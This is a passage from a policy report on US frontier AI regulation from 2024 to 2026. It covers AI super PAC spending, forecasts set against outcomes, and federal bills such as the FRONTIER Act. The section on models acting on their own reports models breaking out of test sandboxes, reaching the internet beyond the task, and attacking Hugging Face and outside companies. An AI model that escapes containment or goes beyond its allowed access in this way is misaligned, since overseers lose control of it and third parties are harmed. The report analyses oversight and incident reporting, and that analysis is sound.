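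A rival network, Public First, followed within months. It supports stronger safeguards and, like Leading the Future, has arms for both parties. Its largest known backer is Anthropic, which gave $40 million to a related nonprofit, Public First Action. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave the nonprofit millions on condition that it not spend the money on elections. Such a condition has limited effect because a group that receives money for its other work can spend more of its remaining funds on candidates.

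The table compares some of the main sums. The election figures come from Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, a guide to AI politics.

| Money | Amount | Side |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy to the Center for AI Safety, 2022 and 2023 | About $10 million | Stronger rules |
| Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz to Leading the Future | $50 million | Lighter rules |
| Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Anna Brockman to Leading the Future | $25 million | Lighter rules |
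| Anthropic to Public First Action | $40 million | Stronger rules |
| AI committees' spending on candidates, 2026 | $27.9 million | Lighter rules |
| AI committees' spending on candidates, 2026 | $44.4 million | Stronger rules |

Andreessen and Horowitz gave one network about five times what Open Philanthropy had given the research nonprofit behind one of SB 1047's sponsors. This supports the groups' reply that industry had much more money. But that reply no longer holds for the 2026 elections, in which committees favouring stronger rules spent about 1.6 times as much on candidates as their opponents. Much of those committees' money came from an AI company and its staff. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts both camps' money as industry money, and finds that AI companies and a few executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups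 before the midterms.

Other totals differ because trackers count different groups. The most widely quoted, $250 million, covers cryptocurrency as well as AI. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, attributes $170 million of this to crypto, leaving about $80 million for AI. Some spending is also hard to trace. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), Leading the Future passed more than $30 million through new companies in Delaware, a practice that a watchdog says breaks federal disclosure rules.

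### Alex Bores's race

Leading the Future chose Bores as its first big target when he ran for Congress in Manhattan. The group said it supported AI regulation but wanted Congress to lead (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*). Bores warned that the attacks would deter other legislators from regulating the industry.

The network spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Together, the two networks put more than 40% of their nationwide primary spending into this contest. Bores finished second to Assemblymember Micah Lasher on 23 June 2026. CBS News projected Lasher's victory in *Assemblyman Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic House primary in NY-12* (2026).

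Leading the Future had spent money to defeat Bores, and he lost, but the result was not a clear verdict against regulation because Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety. Public First could not blame the loss on a lack of money, since it had outspent Leading the Future by almost two to one. Bores said afterwards that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

There is little sign that Bores's defeat frightened other state legislators. The Illinois House passed its frontier AI bill with no votes against while the advertisements against him were running, and Governor Pritzker signed it two weeks after the primary. But OpenAI supported that bill, so legislators may not have expected an attack. A better test would be a bill that both OpenAI and its investors opposed.

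### The midterm results

After the primaries, Leading the Future became more cautious. By Sledge's count, only 5% of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Leading the Future entered three competitive races, for the Senate in South Carolina and for House seats in Montana and North Carolina, and its candidates lost all three. It finished with more than $20 million unspent. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

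Supporters of regulation celebrated the election results. Two newer groups, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, attacked 11 general election candidates they considered too close to the AI industry, and all 11 lost. But most of those candidates were Republicans, in an election where Democrats gained more than 40 House seats and won control of Congress.

Public First's own results suggest that party mattered more than AI policy. Gage lists four Democrats it backed who won and four Republicans it backed who lost, with Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska as the exception. In one Florida district, Leading the Future supported the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, who beat Scott Singer, the Republican supported by Public First. A national swing to the Democrats explains that result more simply than a preference among voters for Leading the Future's views on regulation.

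Voters cared about AI, though often for reasons that have little to do with frontier models. They voted against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. In one poll, 56% said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, note that more voters named other issues, such as corruption and the cost of living, and conclude that AI's effect on the congressional results is unclear. They reached this conclusion even though their newsletter's publisher, the Center for AI Safety, had reason to claim a victory.

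Wiener defeated Connie Chan, whom Nancy Pelosi had endorsed, to win Pelosi's former seat in San Francisco, according to CBS News' *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi* (2026). His campaign benefited from more than $3 million from Public First Action, according to Newsroom America's *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push* (2026). Opponents criticised him for accepting help from a group that Anthropic funds. Wiener replied that the group had supported him because he was the first legislator in the country to introduce and pass AI regulation.

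The dates partly support him, because his first outline came about two years before either network existed, so the money cannot have prompted his interest in the subject. It could still affect what he does next, since he will vote in Congress on rules for Anthropic and Leading the Future has said it will return for the 2028 elections.

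## What was predicted and what happened, 2024 to 2026

During his successful campaign for Pelosi's seat, Wiener told Mission Local of the argument over SB 1047, "It turns out we were right, and the critics were wrong." Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the members of Congress who had opposed the bill, said they did not regret opposing it. Since 2024, developers have built models with several of the abilities that supporters warned about, but no known catastrophe of the size described in the laws has followed.

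| Date and author | Forecast | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, Anthropic | Serious risks might arrive within two or three years | Stronger biological safeguards in May 2025, major gains in hacking ability in April 2026 |
| August 2024, Bengio and colleagues | Some catastrophic risks could emerge "within years, rather than decades" | Models broke into outside companies within two years but did limited damage |
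| August 2024, Dario Amodei | Serious misuse might become possible in as little as one to three years | Possible for hacking within 20 months |
| September 2024, employees of AI companies | Models might soon widen access to biological weapons and help with attacks on infrastructure | Tests point to both abilities, with no known catastrophe |
| August 2024, eight members of Congress | The bill's concerns were "hypothetical" | No longer true of hacking by models, still true of the biological attacks the bill described |
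| September 2024, Yann LeCun | Supporters had a "distorted view" of what AI would soon be able to do | Supporters were closer on hacking, but LeCun had named no ability or date |

Most of the supporters' forecasts used words such as "could" and "may", so two years without incident would not have refuted them. Amodei's forecast is the easiest to check because it gave a range of dates, from August 2025 to August 2027.

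### Hacking

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It gave the model only to selected organisations, mostly large technology companies, so they could fix their software before attackers got similar tools. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser.

An attacker has to find a flaw in software and then turn it into a working attack, a step called exploit development. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined these two skills separately. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, mostly of exploit development, into one index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead.

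The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. Across 21 organisations, serious vulnerabilities were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million of free use, so they were also searching much harder. In curl, a heavily audited software library that several AI tools had already scanned, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos was better mainly at judging which ones were real and serious.

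Britain's AI Security Institute runs simulations in which a model must work through a whole network by itself. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found significant improvement on these simulations. Mythos Preview completed one that no other model had completed, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The institute had estimated in November 2025 that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth a year instead of less than threefold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster rate.

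In May, Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported that a month had passed without the expected surge in attacks. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that early users found people still had to direct the models and check their results. The lack of a surge may be partly due to restricted access, since ordinary criminals could not use Mythos. On 27 August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Some of these companies sell security products and so benefit from such warnings, but they were also describing their own models.

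Attackers were already using AI before Mythos. The blogger foxphilip notes in *5 Takes on Mythos* that the *International AI Safety Report* discussed AI cyber risk in largely hypothetical terms in 2025, while its 2026 edition covered real incidents, such as semi-autonomous attacks by state-level groups.

### Biological weapons

The first sign that supporters might be right about biological risks came in May 2025, eight months after the employees' statement, when Anthropic added stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. A year later, Scott Wisor testified in Illinois that three leading companies had found their models could help someone build a biological weapon.

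This evidence comes from tests and expert judgement, not from attacks. Anthropic's decision in 2025 also reflected uncertainty more than proven danger. The lack of a known attack is just as hard to interpret. The models may help less than they appear to in tests, the safeguards may work, or few people with access to a model may want to build such a weapon.

### Models acting on their own

Critics had found the forecast of harmful autonomous action the easiest to dismiss. In April 2026 a researcher challenged an early version of Mythos to break out of an isolated system and send a message. According to KQED, the model did so and also found a way to reach the wider internet, which the task did not require. In July OpenAI disclosed that another unreleased model had left its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. A day later the company admitted that its models had attacked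 Hugging Face in a campaign of more than 17,000 automated actions.

Other cases soon became public. In August Meta said one of its models had hacked another organisation during testing, the third such disclosure in weeks, according to CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that Anthropic had found a fourth case involving its own model by September. Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May.

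The true number may be higher, because the companies chose what to disclose. OpenAI let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, study the Hugging Face attack. It limited them to 18 days of activity, although it had noticed irregularities as early as May. The groups also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

The incidents show that models can defeat real security measures without being told to, as many supporters of SB 1047 had feared. The incidents are weaker evidence that models have a goal of escaping human control. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out that the agents may just have used every available means to solve the task. OpenAI had also switched off its usual filters for the test.

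### Weaknesses in cryptography

None of the forecasts in the table included the discovery that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December 2026. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their joint statement, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI wrote that the findings "aren’t an immediate threat to the public". The weaknesses do not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies now plan to move their systems to those standards in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now.

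An earlier sign came in July 2026, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described how researchers had used Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a digital signature scheme built to resist quantum computers, and to attack a simplified version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither result affected systems in use.

A patch can fix most software flaws, but these weaknesses are in the mathematics, so everyone who relies on the affected methods has to replace them. This ability could therefore be more disruptive than the hacking that supporters of SB 1047 described. Defenders have some time to prepare because the two companies told the American government first and are withholding their own methods. A statute that lists dangerous abilities could easily have left this one out.

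### Capability and catastrophe in the laws

Legislators used both capability and harm as grounds for legal duties:

| Law | Duties that assume a dangerous capability | Duties or penalties that depend on harm |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code | Testing, risk reduction and security | Serious incident reports, though theft of a model's weights is enough |
| SB 1047 | Precautions before training, no release if the risk is unreasonable | Penalties, which also applied to imminent threats |
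| SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws | Safety frameworks and reports on new models | Most incident reports |

In the summer of 2026, models had dangerous abilities and used them against outside companies, but the damage was far too small to count as a catastrophe. The American incident rules work worst in this situation. If an incident causes no harm, a developer must report it only if the model deceived the developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena argue that a company often cannot know this until someone investigates, even though the report is meant to start that investigation. They would make theft of a model and loss of control reportable even if nobody is hurt.

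A spokesperson for California's Office of Emergency Services defended the narrower rule, telling Mission Local that SB 53 does not aim to cover every security breach at an AI company. That is reasonable, since too many minor reports could hide an important one, but it does not justify leaving out cases where models break out of a test and attack another company.

Fortune (2026) reported in July that some AI security experts had predicted governments would act only after a "Three Mile Island for AI". The 1979 accident at that American nuclear plant killed nobody but led to much stricter regulation. In September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). In November, his office announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight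 (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

### Which triggers would have caught the models

The table applies the main kinds of legal trigger to the models behind these events.

| Trigger | When it would have applied | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue above 500 million dollars | Before training | Does not show which model is dangerous |
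| Training compute above 10^26 operations | Before or during training, very probably | Does not show which abilities the model will have |
| OpenAI's "high" rating for hacking ability | By February 2026, for GPT-5.3-Codex | The developer does the rating |
| OpenAI's "critical" rating for hacking ability | August 2026, for Astra | Came after the Hugging Face attack |
| Public release | Too late for OpenAI's unreleased model | Misses internal testing and use |
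| More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or 1 billion dollars of damage | Never, so far | Gives no warning |

The developers do not publish these models' training compute, but Grok 4 had already passed the American threshold in 2025, so the leading models of 2026 very probably did too. Compute was therefore an early way to identify the right companies, as its defenders had expected, but it could not be used to predict that Mythos would be months ahead of the trend in exploit development.

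Regular tests might have detected dangerous cyber capabilities earlier. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* points out that models already had sophisticated cyber capabilities throughout 2025, and that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 was a notable jump in February 2026. A law that required stronger security at OpenAI's "high" rating would have applied five months before the Hugging Face attack, but a law that required it only at the "critical" rating would have applied too late. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra until it had stronger security controls, but OpenAI did this under its own policy.

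SB 53's duty to summarise assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use covers models before release. But under the clause quoted in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, the summaries are due only every three months by default, so an assessment finished in early June could have reached the state in late August, well after the attack. Arnold and Llerena also argue that if a law requires reports on risk assessments but sets no minimum standard for the assessments, a company can reduce what it has to report by assessing less.

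A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have sped up state AI policy by about two years. The bill's requirement to secure a model before training would have come early enough, but nobody can know whether it would have led OpenAI to build a better test environment.

### Exits, delays and open models

In 2024 opponents predicted that companies would leave California, that developers would hold back their best models or stop releasing open ones, and that start-ups would suffer badly. France and Germany had similar fears for European developers in 2023. By early December 2026, SB 53 had been in force for eleven months. The EU's duties for general-purpose models had applied for sixteen months, but the Commission had been able to enforce them for only four.

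There is little sign so far that AI companies are leaving California. OpenAI is still based in San Francisco, and both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing possibly record stock market listings in September, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI also asked California to make SB 53 stricter. However, investment in AI has grown so fast that it could hide a modest cost from regulation, and the experience of two very large companies is weak evidence of how regulation affects small ones.

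Developers have published little about what compliance costs them. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, writes that SB 53 "imposes very few obligations" and that xAI complies with a bare-bones framework, so the minimum cost is probably small for a company of that size. Most start-ups have no obligations under the law because they have never trained a model above the compute threshold, so the prediction that regulation would crush them has not really been tested.

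Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act caused the best-known restrictions on releases in 2026. Anthropic voluntarily limited Mythos Preview, and OpenAI did the same with Astra's strongest hacking abilities. In June, federal export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to another model, Fable 5. Meta's decision in 2024 to withhold a model from the EU is better evidence for the opponents, though it came a year before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models applied.

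Open models remained available. In June 2026, Uren argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open models were improving so quickly that restricting Mythos would not keep similar abilities from attackers for long. One start-up claimed that even small open models could recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos. Wiener himself now says "the genie is out of the bottle", and notes that many open models come from overseas.

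Li and Lofgren based their predictions about open models largely on SB 1047's rules for modified versions. Those rules never took effect, and SB 53 has no similar ones, so the continued release of open models does not show that Li and Lofgren were wrong about SB 1047. The first version of New York's RAISE Act could have provided some evidence, but legislators removed its ban on risky releases before the law took effect.

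## The fight over a federal law, 2025 to 2026

In 2025 Congress came close to blocking state AI laws before it had federal rules to replace them. In May the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the ban covered laws that "limit", "restrict" or "regulate" AI models and automated decision systems, but spared laws that made AI easier to adopt. A bipartisan group of 40 state attorneys general asked Congress to reject the ban. Negotiators cut it to five years, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill. The original version would have lasted until 2035, years after some forecasters expected AI to match the best human researchers.

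President Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025. He told the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Secretary of Commerce to list the laws the administration considered too burdensome. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. He also asked officials to draft a federal law that would displace state ones, with exceptions for matters such as child safety. But an executive order cannot preempt state law without authority from Congress, and New York and Illinois went ahead with their laws.

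### The Hawley and Blumenthal bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had meanwhile proposed strict federal rules. Their September 2025 bill, the U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), describes AI as advancing "toward human-level capabilities in virtually all domains" and covers systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Department of Energy would have 90 days to set up a testing programme, and developers who did not comply would face fines of at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). Nextgov/FCW's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported that, under the bill, companies could not release a system commercially until it met the programme's safety criteria.

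Within 360 days the department would send Congress a plan for permanent rules, based on the test results and covering signs of scheming, self-replication and AI systems that automate AI development. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* notes that the plan could recommend licensing, a new agency or even nationalisation. MIRI, a research institute that considers superintelligent AI likely to cause a catastrophe, welcomed this.

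Gathering evidence before making rules permanent is sensible when nobody knows which rules will work. But the bill would block releases from the start, based on tests that the department would have three months to prepare. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, and Legisletter lists no later action.

### Mythos and the Fable 5 order

The administration's position changed quickly after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and its hacking abilities in April 2026. Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, recalls that officials had spent months dismissing national security risks from AI while trying to preempt state safety laws. Some were now considering mandatory licensing, similar to the Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines.

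Trump chose a voluntary programme instead. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June invited developers to submit frontier models for a pre-release review of up to 30 days, with the National Security Agency leading the tests of hacking ability. According to Mills's *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (2026), the order explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing.

Ten days later the government restricted a model anyway. On 9 June, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos with added safeguards. Mills reports that researchers found ways around the safeguards, and that the Commerce Department then sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter. Such a letter tells a company that it needs an export licence for a particular product, and the department can send one without first making a general rule. Under export law, giving a foreign national access to controlled technology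 can count as an export even inside the United States. Anthropic could not let foreign nationals use Fable 5 and had to withdraw public access.

By December Anthropic was selling Fable 5.2, a successor to the restricted model, to the public. It is unclear whether the department had withdrawn its letter, granted licences or accepted new safeguards.

Bullock objects that the government was caught by surprise and used powers designed for other technologies, without giving Anthropic due process. He thinks the order created, in practice, a licensing system that no legislature had debated. He takes no position on whether the order was justified.

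### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had published a 269-page discussion draft on 4 June. Obernolte had supported the ten-year ban on state laws and had spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on preemption. Trahan wrote that Mythos had persuaded her to support the bill. In *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), the two argued that AI would be governed in any case and that Congress had to decide whether to build a clear national framework.

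The draft's transparency rules come mostly from SB 53. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) uses the same compute and revenue thresholds, but exempts developers with 50 million dollars or less in annual revenue from all duties. Its definition of a critical safety incident is broader than California's in the most important respect, because it includes theft of a model's weights, loss of control and failure of safeguards even if nobody is hurt. The Hugging Face attack would therefore probably have been reportable. Developers would have 15 days to report an incident and could face fines of up to 1 million dollars for each day of a violation.

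The draft also requires large developers to hire a licensed auditor, called an independent verification organisation, every six months. In Illinois the auditor mainly checks whether a company has kept its promises. Under the federal draft it must also judge whether the company's precautions are good enough, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard could permit a lot of danger. For example, a model with a 1% chance each year of causing a 100 billion dollar disaster has an expected loss of 1 billion dollars a year, so its developer would pass if the auditor expected the model to bring 5 billion dollars of benefits a year.

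The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a group of AI testers in the Commerce Department's standards institute, would license the auditors. The draft would move CAISI out of the institute, authorise $100 million a year for it, and let it write rules on auditors' independence, qualifications and methods. The Secretary of Commerce could also set a minimum quality for companies' safety frameworks. This would address a weakness of SB 53, which accepts almost any framework a company publishes.

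In return, states would lose the power for three years to enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. The draft exempts laws of general application and laws on how people use or deploy AI. According to Roll Call, Trahan's office said the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized" and that state attorneys general could enforce the federal rules.

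Development is hard to separate from deployment. Bullock compares the clause to federal law on slaughterhouses. The Supreme Court held that California's ban on selling meat from inhumanely treated pigs in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which states could not do. A state law on chatbots for children might fail for the same reason if companies could obey it only by training their models differently. Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly override a Texas law against building AI systems to produce child sexual abuse material.

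### Bullock's case for fixing the draft

Bullock calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI so far, but thinks it would do more harm than good as written. He supports a federal law because advanced AI could have very serious national security consequences within ten years, and possibly within two, and he thinks only the federal government has the expertise and authority to deal with them. A capable regulator takes years to build, so he argues that Congress should start before it knows exactly what the regulator will have to do.

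The case for federal auditing is that CAISI could revoke a lenient auditor's licence, whereas Illinois, without rulemaking powers, cannot easily stop developers from hiring one. That argument depends on the government doing the job well. Bullock admits that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had shown little interest in AI safety, but argues that even a weak programme would give a later, more worried administration the legal powers it needs.

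Bullock wanted three changes:

- Preemption should cover only state laws on the same subjects as the federal rules.
- Companies should have a clear legal duty to respond to an auditor's criticism.
- Whistleblower protection should cover serious dangers that break no law, as Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would.

His strongest objection is that a ban would block state laws that nobody has written yet. State legislators wrote the existing laws expecting to add to them as models became more dangerous. A three-year ban that began in January 2027 would last until January 2030. If the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year, they will be 125 times larger at the end of the ban than at the start.

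### Objections from states' defenders, labour and industry

Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake". He argued that the draft would make existing state laws the maximum level of regulation instead of the minimum, and that Congress had failed for two decades to regulate technology companies. Trahan's office could answer in part that state attorneys general would still enforce the federal rules, but the attorneys general could not respond to a new danger that those rules did not mention.

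Labour unions and consumer advocates also objected, and House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The House Democrats' AI commission said the draft did not "meet the enormity of the moment". The draft's main new right for workers was 60 days' notice of a mass layoff in which AI was a substantial factor. The notice would give people time to look for another job but would not limit the layoffs.

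Trade groups had already objected to mandatory audits in Illinois because no established methods existed for them. Judging every six months whether a company's precautions are adequate would require even better methods. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the most important requirements in OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, including audits and severe-risk evaluations, also relied on methods that "do not yet exist".

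Supporters of licensed auditors drew the opposite conclusion from this gap. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an essay in the Washington Examiner, argued that a legal requirement would bring money and talent into a field of a few small groups, such as METR and Apollo Research. This argument works if the first audits are mainly a way to develop methods, but it is weaker if the public treats an early pass as proof that a model is safe.

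### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July Obernolte, Trahan and four other members introduced the draft's frontier AI provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). They dropped the sections on schools, jobs and research, and the whistleblower protections. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, pointed out that seven weeks from draft to introduction is fast for Congress.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the 10^26 threshold but sorts companies by both revenue and spending on AI development, counted over three years:

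| | Revenue | AI development spending | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model, report incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | More than 50 million dollars | At least 1 billion dollars | Also publish and follow a safety framework, register, and have a yearly audit of compliance |
| Very large frontier developer | More than 5 billion dollars | At least 10 billion dollars | Also have a licensed verifier judge whether precautions are adequate, at least every six months |

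A company enters a tier only if it meets both tests, so a laboratory that spent 5 billion dollars on training but sold almost nothing would need no safety framework. This gap matters most if AI advances quickly, because investors might then fund a company that plans to build extremely capable AI before selling any products.

The Commerce Department could raise the bill's compute and money thresholds but not lower them. The bill directs the department to consider improvements in algorithms when it reviews the thresholds every two years, but such improvements are mainly a reason to lower a compute threshold. If a developer built a dangerous model with 5 × 10^25 operations, the department could not bring it under the law.

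Very large developers must tell their verifier within 14 days how they will respond to its recommendations, and the verifier then has seven days to say whether the response is adequate. The bill does not require developers to adopt the recommendations, although the department could specify by regulation when corrective action is mandatory. The bill therefore only partly resolves Bullock's complaint about enforcement. It also protects licensed verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. This protection makes it easier for a small nonprofit to take on the work, but the main penalty for a careless verifier is then losing its licence.

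### The power to stop a model

The FRONTIER Act's largest addition is an emergency procedure that would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". Orders would also apply to modified copies and to later models trained substantially on the original's outputs, which would close the distillation gap in the state laws.

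Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March:

1. The developer has until 11 March to request a hearing.
2. If it applies on the last day, the Secretary must decide by 10 April and has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
3. The provisional order lapses by 15 April at the latest, unless the Secretary replaces it with a final one.
4. A final order issued on 15 April lasts until 14 July, and the Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time on the basis of new findings.

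Until a final order was issued, courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds, so a developer might lose its main product for six weeks without an ordinary appeal. Violating an order could cost 10 million dollars a day, and people who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

The procedure would also limit the government. No official, "including the President", could use another power to stop a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If the administration had restricted Fable 5 on those grounds, it would have had to give reasons, offer a hearing and notify Congress. But the bill defines catastrophic risk almost as narrowly as SB 53 does, so an administration that cited a different danger, such as espionage, could still try to use export controls.

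### Narrower preemption without an end date

The new bill would displace state rules only on disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, and only where they concern catastrophic risk. It expressly protects state laws on children's safety, and state laws on the use of AI that place no duties on model development. Nat Purser of AVERI, a research institute that promotes AI auditing, praised the narrower preemption clause in a statement published by Capitol Releases. But the bill drops the three-year limit, so preemption would last until Congress repealed it.

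The clause bars states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" in these areas. The bill leaves unclear whether a duty that California created in 2025 counts as new, so a court might have to decide whether states can still enforce SB 53 and the laws copied from it.

The clause also seems to leave room for some stricter state laws. A state could not require an audit or official approval, but a simple ban on releasing an unreasonably dangerous model, as in SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, falls outside the three subjects. The FRONTIER Act might therefore displace the mild laws that states had passed but allow this harsher one. A developer would probably argue in court that such a ban conflicts with the federal scheme.

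### The Senate draft and the SAFE AI Act

The Hugging Face attack gave legislators another reason to hurry. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wanted to add rules on containing models during tests and bring the bill to a committee vote in September, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. On 16 September, Trahan and Representative Don Beyer led a bipartisan appeal urging House leaders to act immediately. The bill was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee that month, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

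Senators were working on a different approach. Stan, relaying a Reuters report, describes talks among the Republican leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their draft would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of an unsafe model, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would test the models. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. The draft would also override state AI laws, but the senators had published no text by mid-September, so it was unclear which ones.

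On 19 November Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act with the Democrat Sara Jacobs and the Utah Republican Celeste Maloy. The outline includes safety frameworks, incident reports, outside checks, civil penalties and emergency authority over dangerous models. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling", meaning states could pass stronger laws (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Beyer said the three were still seeking advice on the legal text.

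The proposals differ most in whether the government could stop a model and what would happen to state law:

| Proposal | What it covers | Power to stop a model | State law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley and Blumenthal, September 2025 | Above 10^26 operations | No release before federal testing | No preemption |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Above 10^26 operations and 50 million dollars of revenue, with most duties above 500 million | No emergency power | Three-year bar on laws specifically regulating development |
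| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Above 10^26 operations, with further duties by revenue and spending | Emergency orders against development, release or internal use | Permanent bar on three subjects |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | The most capable models | Government can block release, subject to court challenge | Overridden, extent unpublished |
| SAFE AI Act outline, November 2026 | Frontier models | Emergency authority over serious and immediate dangers | States may go further |

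### What short timelines imply for Congress

People who expected dangerous AI in the near future disagreed about what Congress should do. Bullock argued that short timelines were a reason to build a federal regulator immediately. Carson wanted states to remain free to act because the technology was moving so fast. Both arguments are sound, and they conflict only if Congress makes preemption of state laws a condition of passing a federal one. The SAFE AI Act avoids the conflict because it does not preempt state laws, but it therefore offers less to Republicans and companies that want a single national standard.

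Short timelines also make it risky to write detailed rules into a statute, as Anthropic had argued about SB 1047. The FRONTIER Act leaves most details to regulations that the department must review every year. This is better than a fixed list of tests, but regulations take time. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, the department would have until about July to write its main rules, and safety frameworks would be due in January 2028. The first verifiers' assessments could come even later, because very large developers would have a year to hire a verifier after the department licensed the first one. Lifland and colleagues expected AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, before most of these duties would apply. However, the Secretary could use the emergency power as soon as the bill became law.

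How much the length of preemption matters also depends on when someone expects such AI. If it arrives in 2027, even a three-year ban on state laws would cover the most dangerous period. Someone who expects it around 2050 would see little harm in a three-year ban and have more reason to worry about the FRONTIER Act's permanent one.

### The position in December 2026

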